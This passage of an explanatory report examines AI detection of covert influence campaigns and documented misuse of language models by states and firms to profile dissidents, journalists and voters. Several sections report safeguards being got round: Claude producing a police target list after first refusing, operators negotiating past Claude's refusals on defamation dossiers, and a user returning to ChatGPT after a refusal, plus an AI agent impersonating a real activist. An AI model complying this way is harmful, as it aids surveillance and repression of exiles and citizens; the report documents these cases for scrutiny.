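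Revilla and colleagues haven't tested the classifier on messages from other sources, and they call the counterfactual part a proof of concept because its estimates are still fairly inaccurate. They also warn that the line between conspiratorial and critical speech is contested, and that the labels record the annotators' decisions and are "not a ground truth about legitimate speech". They want people to use the classifier only to support human decisions.

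A bigger problem for catching covert campaigns is that the two labels describe only what a message says, even though the researchers describe their goal as separating legitimate criticism from *coordinated* conspiracy narratives. Flagging a sincere believer's conspiracy post therefore counts as a successful detection, and the correct label for a paid troll's ordinary criticism of lockdowns is "critical".

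### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because genuine accounts vastly outnumber covert ones. Take a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to covert campaigns. A detector catches 95% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 950 covert accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, which is 1% of 999,000. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

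$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

The table shows what happens if the detector still catches 95% of the covert accounts but makes fewer mistakes about genuine ones.

| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | About 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | About 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | About 100 | About 90% |

If the detector in the first row caught all 1,000 covert accounts, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Precision depends much more on how many covert accounts there are, which nobody knows in advance. With 100 covert accounts instead of 1,000, precision would drop below 1%.

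The Telegram classifier would have the same problem. More than a third of its test messages were conspiracy theories, and about 90% of its "conspiracy" labels were correct. If it made mistakes at the same rates on 100,000 messages, of which only 1,000 were conspiracy theories, it would flag about 890 of those and about 5,100 critical messages. Only about 15% of its flags would then be correct.

One answer is to have people check every flag. At ten minutes per account, the 10,940 flags in the first row would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's working time. A large platform may be able to afford this, but a small election team couldn't do it in the last week of a campaign. Tired reviewers may also start to trust the software, a tendency known as automation bias, which Lange and Lechterman list among the weaknesses of disinformation detection.

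Adding a second automated test would help more. Suppose the first test compares texts and the second compares timing, and the second also catches 95% of covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 903 covert accounts and 100 genuine ones, and precision would rise to 90%. Stampe and Grimme's advice to combine several methods therefore seems sound, but the gain will be much smaller if both tests tend to flag the same genuine people.

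### Who gets mistaken for a campaign?

For example, activists who all post the same message at an agreed time fail both the text test and the timing test for the same reason, even though they are genuine and aren't hiding anything.

Silva and colleagues' method treats sharing a rare item as more suspicious than sharing a popular one. Reporters find rare documents as part of their job, so several who link to the same newly leaked document could look coordinated.

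Diaspora communities also share unusual sources, such as exile newspapers in a language few of their neighbours read. Their posting times can mislead analysts too. Nine in the evening in Toronto is nine or ten in the morning in Beijing, so an analyst who compares posting times with foreign working hours could mistake a Chinese Canadian posting after dinner for someone starting work in a Beijing office.

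The way developers build the software may harm speakers of dialects. Lange and Lechterman argue that a system can learn one community's way of writing as the norm for truthful writing, and then misclassify messages from marginalised communities that write differently. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Accuracy may vary between languages. When Fraile-Hernández and colleagues gave their largest model human-written descriptions of the main narratives, it scored 0.60 on Russian articles and 0.41 on Hindi ones. They had only 32 Russian and 35 Hindi articles, and the scores reflect missed narratives as well as false alarms. Still, a team that has tested its software only in English shouldn't assume it is as accurate in Hindi, let alone in a language with much less training text.

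Narrative detectors may also flag people who quote or discuss a suspicious message. A fact-checker who repeats a false story to correct it could be flagged, for example. Kruk and colleagues' model made a similar mistake when people mentioned dog whistles without endorsing them.

Citizens who believe the story a campaign is spreading are perhaps the hardest people to separate from the campaign. In Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), the legal scholar Henning Lahmann cites the 2023 panic about bedbugs in Paris, which some people blamed on Russia. Lahmann thinks Russian operatives probably didn't start the rumour and only exploited it once it had taken off. A narrative detector would correctly put a worried Parisian and a Russian operative in the same cluster, because both were telling the same story.

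Monitoring can also make these errors worse over time. A police researcher whom Stampe and Grimme interviewed described a vicious cycle in predictive policing, where officers who watch an area more closely find more offences there and then have a reason to keep watching. The same could happen when analysts monitor a diaspora group. The more of its posts they collect, the more suspicious ones they will find, even if the group is no more likely than any other to contain covert accounts.

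The harm from wrongly flagging ordinary speech depends on how officials respond. Lange and Lechterman point out that an agency that only wants to correct the public record doesn't need to know why people spread a falsehood, but one that wants to punish them generally does. Software rarely has good evidence of motive. A detector may therefore be accurate enough for deciding which rumour to answer but far too inaccurate for deciding whom to punish.

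Even mild responses can affect people who have done nothing wrong. During the pandemic, Facebook attached a link to official information to every post that mentioned vaccines. This way it didn't have to judge which posts were false, but Lange and Lechterman object that the link also cast doubt on the ones that were fine.

### Is the threat serious enough to justify state use?

These errors would be easier to accept if covert campaigns clearly did serious damage. Those who want governments to use AI against such campaigns can point to many real operations, including the hundreds of incidents that EEAS analysts recorded in 2025. In Slovakia, a fake recording in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud circulated two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, when the media had to stay silent about the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the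 first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence revealed a months-long campaign to help a pro-Russian candidate.

Supporters also argue that only AI can match the speed and volume of such campaigns. Some want to go well beyond detection. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that the armed forces use a team of people and machines, which they would let take down messages and ban or punish their authors as a last resort.

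Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) give the most detailed reply in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*. They accept that hostile states keep attempting "cognitive warfare", a term NATO uses for attempts to manipulate what whole populations think and do, but say there is little evidence that it works. Most of the experts interviewed for ATHENA, an EU-funded research project on the subject, conceded that it is very hard to show that a campaign directly changed people's behaviour. Studies have also found mixed results on how persuasive AI-written propaganda is.

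They argue that the recording in Slovakia probably wouldn't have attracted much attention by itself, because only 18% of voters trusted the government before the vote and Russian influence efforts had been under way for years. They accept that Russia campaigned hard on TikTok in Romania, but note that many voters already saw the main parties as corrupt and were furious with them. These points make it doubtful that the campaigns decided the results, but they don't show that the campaigns had no effect. A small effect can decide a close election, and nobody can rerun the vote without the campaign to measure it.

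Supporters can therefore appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a possible danger before scientists know how large it is. The Romanian case strengthens their argument, because annulling an election is an extreme remedy and exposing the campaign months earlier would have done far less damage to people's rights.

Precaution can justify almost any restriction on speech. The legal scholar Martin Husovec, whom Lahmann and colleagues cite, warns that it could easily give regulators broad political powers over what people say. Lahmann and colleagues would let the state use AI against a campaign only if the law provides for it, the measure is proportionate, and an authority has declared a serious threat to public security or health. This would rule out routine monitoring, but it might also keep the state from acting in time, because a campaign that runs quietly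 for months before an election may not look like a crisis until after the votes are counted.

The critics' other main objection is that correcting citizens' beliefs is paternalistic. Lahmann and colleagues use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with people, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe. They argue that citizens in a democracy are entitled to choose their own sources, including bad ones, and that people will speak less freely if they fear a penalty for being wrong. Official corrections may also not work. In the Verfassungsblog article, Lahmann imagines someone who distrusts the government getting an official phone alert saying that a story about vaccine dangers is false and part of a Russian campaign. The alert seems unlikely to make that person trust the government more.

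The objection is much weaker when the government only reveals who is behind a message. A reader who learns that a foreign state pays for a "local newspaper" can still decide to believe it, and has more information for deciding. Lahmann and colleagues would reply that detection has drawbacks even if nobody removes or corrects anything. A system that learns to tell hostile accounts from others also needs data on allies and uninvolved people, and once it has flagged something, officials will feel pressure to act.

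This reply works well against a system that monitors everyone's posts, but a government doesn't always need such a system to reveal a sponsor. It can often do so by starting with suspicious websites and tracing who funds them, without classifying what its own citizens say.

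## How have authoritarian states used them against journalists and dissidents?

Security agencies in China and Iran, and contractors who appear to work for them, have used language models to turn news articles and social media posts into threat briefings, profiles and lists of people to watch. Russian agencies have done similar work mostly by hand, and their most ambitious automated systems were still unfinished or already abandoned when hackers exposed them. The evidence is good on who the targets were but weak on what happened to them next. None of the investigators traced a particular arrest or attack to a particular piece of automated analysis.

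### Briefings on unwelcome news

The Chinese contractor whom Anthropic caught changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" collected 15 to 30 or more articles a day from Western and Taiwanese news outlets and from platforms such as Weibo, X and Telegram. Acting as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government, Claude scored the articles and rewrote them as briefings, with scare quotes around "human rights violations". The briefings covered dissidents, foreign media, diaspora communities, labour and student activists, religious groups, Taiwanese politicians and human rights organisations.

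One person could read thirty articles a day in a morning, so the contractor probably gained more from automatic translation and formatting than from any increase in scale. Anthropic treats the steady daily volume as a sign of a bureaucracy at work. It has medium confidence that the user was a contractor for government clients rather than a government body.

A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily "situational awareness" briefings on overseas dissidents and civil society groups. Software scraped a standing list of civil society outlets before each briefing, and Claude wrote up the results in a government template that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked for practical details of events abroad, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. These details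 go beyond what a news digest needs, and Anthropic calls this "pre-operational" intelligence, meaning scouting ahead of an operation.

Anthropic links that bureau to two other users who did "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One was apparently a municipal cyber police unit. Its software collected posts through an automated browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. It also tracked "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", a popular X account that publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. Anthropic doesn't say what the database contained, but the database may have helped the unit identify the people behind accounts.

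The other user, a police academy student, gave Claude a weekly stability report. Claude initially refused, then produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and assigned them to categories such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and watching their movements closely. The student's list may never have reached a working officer, but a single prompt was enough to sort these people, who had grievances against officials and were not prominent exiles, by how the police should act against them.

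### From posts to people

One unit in Iran analyzed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 named opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It used social-network analysis, a family of methods that researchers also use to link accounts in covert campaigns, and had Claude assess what the unit regarded as opposition sentiment. Another Iran-linked user built software to map the membership of a private 244-member Telegram group.

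The unit that analysed the tweets belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit shared a case-management system, Arman, with a second unit in the city of Qom. A person's file in Arman contains their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

With Claude's help, the Qom unit wrote software to unmask users of a messaging app and to match phone numbers to identities. It also built a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected users' identities in bulk from major social networks. Tools like these let a state identify people without asking a foreign platform for their names.

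Anthropic has high confidence that both units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies, and it found evidence that they took requests from senior officials. The units seem to have been selective. The UK Home Office's *Social media, surveillance and sur place activities*, a guide for officials who decide asylum claims, reports no evidence that Iran monitors the online activity of all its citizens, but notes that Iranian intelligence targets high-profile dissidents abroad. A few thousand files a year would be consistent with such targeting.

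Private companies also sell this kind of profiling. In June 2026 Anthropic found a user building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and got back each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group, with confidence ratings. The six groups were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural, and they overlap, since a young conscript in Tehran could belong to three of them. A confidence rating can make such a guess look like a measurement. The platform also sorted diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the government. Its final product was a briefing in formal Arabic that broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives.

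Anthropic attributes the platform to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or to someone acting for it. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and the capabilities it advertised closely match what Anthropic saw, which gives the attribution some outside support. The brochure also offered fake accounts for infiltrating private chat groups, followed by phishing. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the infiltration or phishing on real targets. It thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf but doesn't name any.

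The user who planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists had much more private material. This person worked in Chinese and had used other software to extract conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched identities across platforms, mapped networks and wrote profiles that noted money troubles, separation from family and disillusionment. The user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because the Chinese authorities could pressure those relatives.

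The main aim was to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, which Beijing regards as terrorist groups. Many intelligence services would try to watch such groups, but the same user also drew up plans to suppress Uyghur diaspora media, especially journalists at the *Uyghur Post*. The plans combined mass complaints to platforms, attempts to discredit the journalists as a foreign front, and amplification by bots. Anthropic describes this campaign only as a plan. It calls the operation aligned with the Chinese government, and its "low confidence" applies only to whether the user was a contractor for state security or part of it.

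### Tools that may never have run

In most of these cases, Claude did the analysis, so Anthropic could see it happen. OpenAI mostly saw people writing about tools that, if they ran at all, ran somewhere else.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool read posts and comments on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that these findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

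Those claims come from marketing copy, and sellers of surveillance tools have a reason to exaggerate. But some version of the tool probably existed, because another user in the group was debugging code for it. The code mostly relied on Llama 3.1, a small Meta model that people can run on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool.

The evidence about the two tools in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) is even less certain. One user wanted a project plan and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn when certain people travelled. The user never defined "high-risk".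 Neither person used ChatGPT for monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a government body had used either tool.

Other users asked ChatGPT about real targets. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't answer either question.

Russia's security service, the FSB, tried to build its own system and failed. In spring 2024 its Second Service commissioned PAUK ("spider") from Micord, a company in Kazan. The Second Service officially protects the constitutional order, but Meduza's *The Russian counterterrorism unit behind Alexei Navalny's poisoning* (2026) describes its work in practice as suppressing dissent. Hackers broke into Micord in December 2025, and the files reached the Russian investigative outlet IStories, which published them in *AI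 at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026).

*Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes the tool's design. A crawler would gather reports from selected websites and Telegram channels, and officers would rate and categorise them. A chatbot would then search the reports together with material from closed sources. Its answers could include a person's full name, date of birth, phone number and number plate. The FSB expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later. Micord stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system.

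FSB officers were already doing much of this work. The FSB gave Micord news briefings from January 2024 to June 2025 to help train and test PAUK, and IStories analysed nearly 5,000 items from them. Many were about Islamist activity or political violence, which any security service would follow. But more than 550 came from independent Russian outlets, and in the first half of 2025 one item in six came from Activatica, which covers civic activism. One briefing included protests over utility prices in Ufa and over the relocation of an ambulance station.

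### How Russia's censor did it by hand

An earlier leak shows that a state can do much of this with very little AI. In November 2022 Belarusian hackers said they had copied the files of the General Radio Frequency Centre (GRFC), part of the Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor. The centre confirmed the attack but denied that the hackers had reached classified information. IStories (2023) found that the centre employed more than 1,000 people, who searched daily for published criticism of Vladimir Putin and sent reports to the presidential administration and the security forces.

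The centre also compiled files on individuals. In *The All-Seeing State Eye* (2023), IStories identified 940 people on whom staff had gathered information between 2020 and 2022 so that the state could declare them "foreign agents". People with this status must label everything they publish and report their spending in detail, or face fines and eventually prosecution. Staff also tracked 472 opinion leaders and all their known social media accounts. According to Russian Election Monitor's *Monitoring of the Monitors*, one table in these files included categories for opposition media staff, election observers and human rights defenders. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023) adds that the leak contained personal information on journalists at outlets the state had already labelled foreign agents.

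By February 2023, 149 of the 940 people were on the official register. This overlap is one of the clearest documented links between monitoring and punishment, but it doesn't show that the files caused the listings. The Justice Ministry made the final decision, and it sometimes requested a file on a person it had already decided to check. The centre's staff couldn't work out why some people with files were listed and others weren't.

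Managers wanted software to take over. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) reproduces a list of 101 topics for a planned system called Vepr ("boar"). The list includes child pornography and school shootings alongside "antimilitarism", criticism of Russian healthcare and the work of named news outlets. The plans also called for agreeing with the FSB on who counted as a "violator".

Staff trained software to identify dangerous outlets on the websites of media that the state had already declared foreign agents. A system trained this way learns to find publications that resemble those the government has already punished, so a high accuracy score would show only that it imitated earlier decisions well.

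The centre's neural network did badly in early tests, which covered other kinds of banned content. In January 2022 human checkers confirmed 79% of what it flagged as child pornography, but only 14% of what it flagged as related to Islamic State and 20% for Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group. Keyword lists did better on both groups, at 27% and 30%. IStories found no evidence in the files that the network could yet detect political opposition. A machine-learning expert who had taken part in the centre's AI meetings said that several hundred human moderators would be far cheaper than full automation. That objection was reasonable at the time but is weaker now that classifiers can work without labelled examples.

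### China's market for monitoring

Chinese agencies can buy monitoring software from many competing companies, as Ohlberg explains in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). A 2016 directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", meaning bursts of criticism that could embarrass officials. Hospitals, courts, universities, tax bureaus and the police now buy monitoring services. Hospitals that only track complaints about themselves still help fund the industry that supplies those hunting dissidents.

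This market also reaches people abroad. Incidents can start on foreign platforms, so even the governments of small Chinese cities with few international ties want their suppliers to monitor Western social media. An exile who writes about corruption in their hometown could therefore appear in a local official's daily report.

Leaks from two companies give some idea of what suppliers can do. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm, became public in 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* records a report that GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. The Taipei Times (2026) describes a GoLaxy database of Taiwanese political figures that lists their homes, job histories and religion. The Record reports that GoLaxy also had files on 2,000 American public figures.

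GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency (The Wire China, *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025). An institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

The second company, the hacking contractor I-Soon, sold tools to identify people who post under pseudonyms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Chinese state agents use them to unmask people on X and other foreign platforms.

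*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the research group C4ADS that used more than 300,000 procurement records to examine surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records are good evidence of what agencies wanted to buy, but not of how well the products worked or whom the agencies used them on.

### How complete is the record?

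The table compares the main cases by how firmly investigators know who was behind them and whether anyone was using the tool.

| Case | Who was behind it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese opinion-monitoring briefings | Contractor for government clients (medium confidence) | In daily use |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" reports | Users linked to municipal police and state security | In use, with a police dashboard still in testing |
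| Uyghur profiles and media plan | Government-aligned user, possibly a contractor (low confidence) | Profiles in use, media campaign only planned |
| Iranian tweet analysis and Arman | Paramilitary and domestic security units (high confidence) | In use |
| S2T platform | S2T or someone acting for it | Pilot |
| Qianyue assistant | Users probably in China | Sales pitches and code |
| "Probe" and Uyghur travel model | Users apparently linked to government bodies | Proposals only |
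| PAUK | FSB, according to its contractor's files | Abandoned |
| Russian "foreign agent" files | State regulator, according to its own files | In use, mostly by hand |
| Vepr | State regulator, according to its own files | Planned |

Each AI company sees only what happens on its own service and decides which cases to publish. OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot". AI companies cannot see what people do with models run on the users' own machines, as the Peer Review users apparently did. The public record therefore overrepresents operators willing to do sensitive work on an American company's servers, who may well be less careful than others, and it cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is.

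The companies also have their own reasons to publish. OpenAI, for example, presents its October cases alongside its policy argument for "democratic AI". That doesn't make the cases false, but outsiders can't inspect the prompts and must trust the company's reading of them. Reports are more credible when sources overlap. Several months before Anthropic reported that a Chinese police unit was tracking Teacher Li, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote about efforts to harass the same account.

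Harrison and Wisniak (2026) think the known cases probably understate the problem, partly because people who report repression can put themselves at further risk. They also admit that it is often hard to tell whether a government used AI or some other digital tool, so their study for the civil society group ECNL, *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, mixes documented cases with hypothetical ones.

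### What did AI replace?

Language models now do a lot of translation. The user who tried to recruit informants in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, whether the deception was convincing.

These tools have also replaced some analysts. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account supports a narrower claim, that one operator ran four streams of work at once. The dossiers covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Their templates included each target's "grab handles", meaning anything officials could use as leverage. Anthropic believes the users were aligned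 with the Chinese government, and one claimed to be a state information security officer.

Authoritarian states also need fewer engineers than before. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build an interception platform for state intelligence that covers about 25 million SIM cards and can generate a dossier on any phone number. The platform collects calls and messages rather than news, but the Qom unit relied on Claude for programming in much the same way.

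Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target, as Sabin reports in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The religious affairs operator, for instance, told Claude to apply the state's existing label of "evil cult" to Falun Gong.

Faster compilation could still change whom agencies keep dossiers on. An agency that needs a week of an analyst's time for each dossier will probably reserve them for important people. If a dossier takes minutes, the agency can also compile one on a college instructor at a Falun Gong-affiliated institution, as the religious affairs desk did.

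The private data, including the WhatsApp conversations, the police database and the Iranian identity records, came from sources other than AI. People still do much of the work of repression. The user in OpenAI's 2026 case claimed that 300 operators in one Chinese province were working on online influence operations.

These operations didn't need the most powerful models. Sabin notes that every surveillance case in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the company's newer and stronger Fable or Mythos models. An operator who loses access to Claude may therefore be able to continue with an openly available model, and Klein said some already have.

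### What happened to the people targeted?

Many of these cases are early steps towards transnational repression, in which a government intimidates or silences exiles and diaspora members abroad. Ronald Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026), his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee, he warned that states combine data from many sources into dossiers on exiles' homes, routes and relationships. In the worst cases, he said, these dossiers accompany assaults, kidnappings or murders.

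Before the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Saudi intelligence used spyware to hack the phone of his confidant Omar Abdulaziz and read their private messages for months. Narrative analysis of public posts couldn't have revealed those messages, although it could help a state decide whose phone to hack.

Harrison and Wisniak's closest example of automated monitoring is an AI system that Egypt deployed to scan platforms including Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp for 26 topics, ranging from defamation of religion to calls for illegal demonstrations. Monitoring by successive governments has since led to activists being arrested and prosecuted for their posts, but this does not show that the AI system identified those activists. Harrison and Wisniak say the monitoring "may" also cover Egyptians abroad.

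OpenAI's 2026 case contains the most detailed claims about harm to exiles. In that case, a user had ChatGPT polish progress reports on what the police called "cyber special operations" against dissidents. The reports mentioned AI systems for monitoring and profiling targets, but the attacks relied heavily on staff and fake accounts.

OpenAI could check some of the claims. The user described a campaign to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and fake obituaries and pictures of gravestones had indeed spread online in August 2023. The user also claimed that operators had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason. Both his account and Teacher Li's were still active at the end of that month.

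The user's other claims are harder to check. The user said that some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely, and that police inside China arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A police employee might exaggerate such results to impress superiors, but some of the harassment demonstrably took place, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the other claims.

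Self-censorship may be the most widespread harm, and it is especially hard to attribute to any one tool. Harrison and Wisniak cite a finding that 40% of women journalists who reported online threats or harassment had stopped covering certain stories, but this figure isn't specific to AI. In long interviews with exiles, the Citizen Lab found many who had withdrawn from their diaspora communities out of fear, though the interviews began in the late 2010s and so mostly predate the current models. Some exiles had abandoned their devices or social media accounts because they couldn't tell whether these were safe.

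## How does the same analysis help people run influence operations?

Automated narrative analysis helps propagandists choose whom to address and which grievance to exploit, and then see whether a campaign is spreading. Some companies sell monitoring and fake accounts together. Most of the operations that AI companies exposed in 2026 seem to have reached few real people, though, and there is little evidence on how much they would have gained from better audience analysis.

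### The planning cycle

In a typical campaign, the planners map an audience and its grievances, see which stories are already spreading, choose a message, publish it, measure the response, adjust, and then repeat the cycle. Advertisers and health departments work in much the same way. At each stage, the planners need information that a defensive tool already produces.

| Stage | Output of a defensive tool | Use to a propagandist |
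|---|---|---|
| Map the audience | Narratives and stances in each community | Find a group with a grievance |
| See what spreads | Growth in posts about each narrative | Pick a story that is gaining ground |
| Choose a message | Typical wording, heroes and villains | Write in the audience's own terms |
| Publish | Maps of who passes stories to whom | Find people whose reposts travel far |
| Measure | Counts before and after a correction | Counts before and after a launch |
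| Adjust | Stories that fade or keep returning | Drop some messages and repeat others |

In the fuel-price example, a hostile planner might well start with the report's row about what the rise cost ordinary people. The anger is real, so fake accounts could amplify it without inventing any facts. Removing names from the report would help protect the angry residents from the police, but it would do little to hinder the planner, who wouldn't need to know who they are.

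The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions that works for Russia's presidential administration, planned a single project that covered most of this cycle. The plan leaked in 2026, and the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates it. Software would collect posts from 10,000 accounts every day, and the agency would place 2,000 messages a month on social media. Monthly reports would then cover how narratives spread, how opinion leaders influence each other and what people were discussing. These are targets rather than results, but the leak also contains screenshots of a similar monitoring tool, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026).

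Some of the agency's monitoring is quite ordinary. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a report for which the agency searched Polish media for divisive statements. It picked out a politician's remarks about Israel, which had led to a public clash with the Israeli ambassador. A Polish government press office might have included the same remarks in its daily media summary.

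### A counter-disinformation product with a thousand fake accounts

A platform that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, is the clearest example of an offensive product with a defensive label. It posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and counter-disinformation, but its own documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The company sold access to the platform, and the main target was Malaysia.

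The operators used Claude to build a targeting system from census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. The system profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty. An election commission could use similar profiles to work out where a false rumour would be most dangerous.

The platform ran more than 1,000 fake accounts on X to spread messages. Its software made each account behave like a real person's for a while before using it in a campaign. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse took genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. The site also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without crediting them.

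The operators also produced fake intelligence dossiers that made false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued their work.

For the measuring stage, they had dashboards that tracked likes and views for each target. Users could also set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account, though this doesn't show that the prime minister commissioned the work. The request suggests that some of the views the platform measured were ones it had faked, which might impress a client but would reveal little about what voters thought.

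The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, although Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. If the company had won the contract, the regulator might have bought monitoring from a firm that was running fake accounts in the same country.

### Profiles of lawmakers, journalists and people in Iran

The Malaysian platform profiled constituencies, but other operations profiled individuals. In one, a user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a standing instruction file about dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended readers, and Anthropic has high confidence in the link to Emirati officials.

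The user researched 18 members of the European Parliament and a number of prominent journalists, and built a file on each. The user also compiled dossiers on United Nations special rapporteurs who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

Lobbyists also keep notes on lawmakers, but this user combined the files with extensive deception. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and published human rights reports through a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council under the name of a real Sudanese human rights group, and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences.

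A second operation supported the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front, although it is unclear how far the leadership controlled them. The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran and sorted those people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group.

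They also had an AI agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological dossiers on dozens of people. The planning cycle is shorter here because the operator can use each reply to plan the next message within a single chat.

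An opposition movement can therefore do this kind of profiling as well as a government can. The movement can also endanger the people it hopes to win over, since a leaked list of Iranians sorted by politics and arrest history would be very useful to the Iranian police.

### Monitoring and propaganda by the same people

In October 2025, the Chinese police-linked user who wrote about the fake death of Jie Lijian also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan drew on complaints about issues that affected Japanese voters more directly, such as the cost of living, immigration and American tariffs. It also proposed sending politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

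ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user had it polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The police had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The original plan included positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia, but the progress report didn't mention the region. By then the campaign was entirely about Japanese grievances.

This user's other reports on "cyber special operations" listed more than 100 tactics and mentioned using AI for monitoring, translation and writing content. The user claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two openly available Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but using AI for both monitoring and writing content makes sense for a unit whose job is to find critics and drown them out.

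OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the same combination in a campaign it calls "Tech and Tariffs". A cluster of accounts, probably in China, had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The cartoons were to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with comments.

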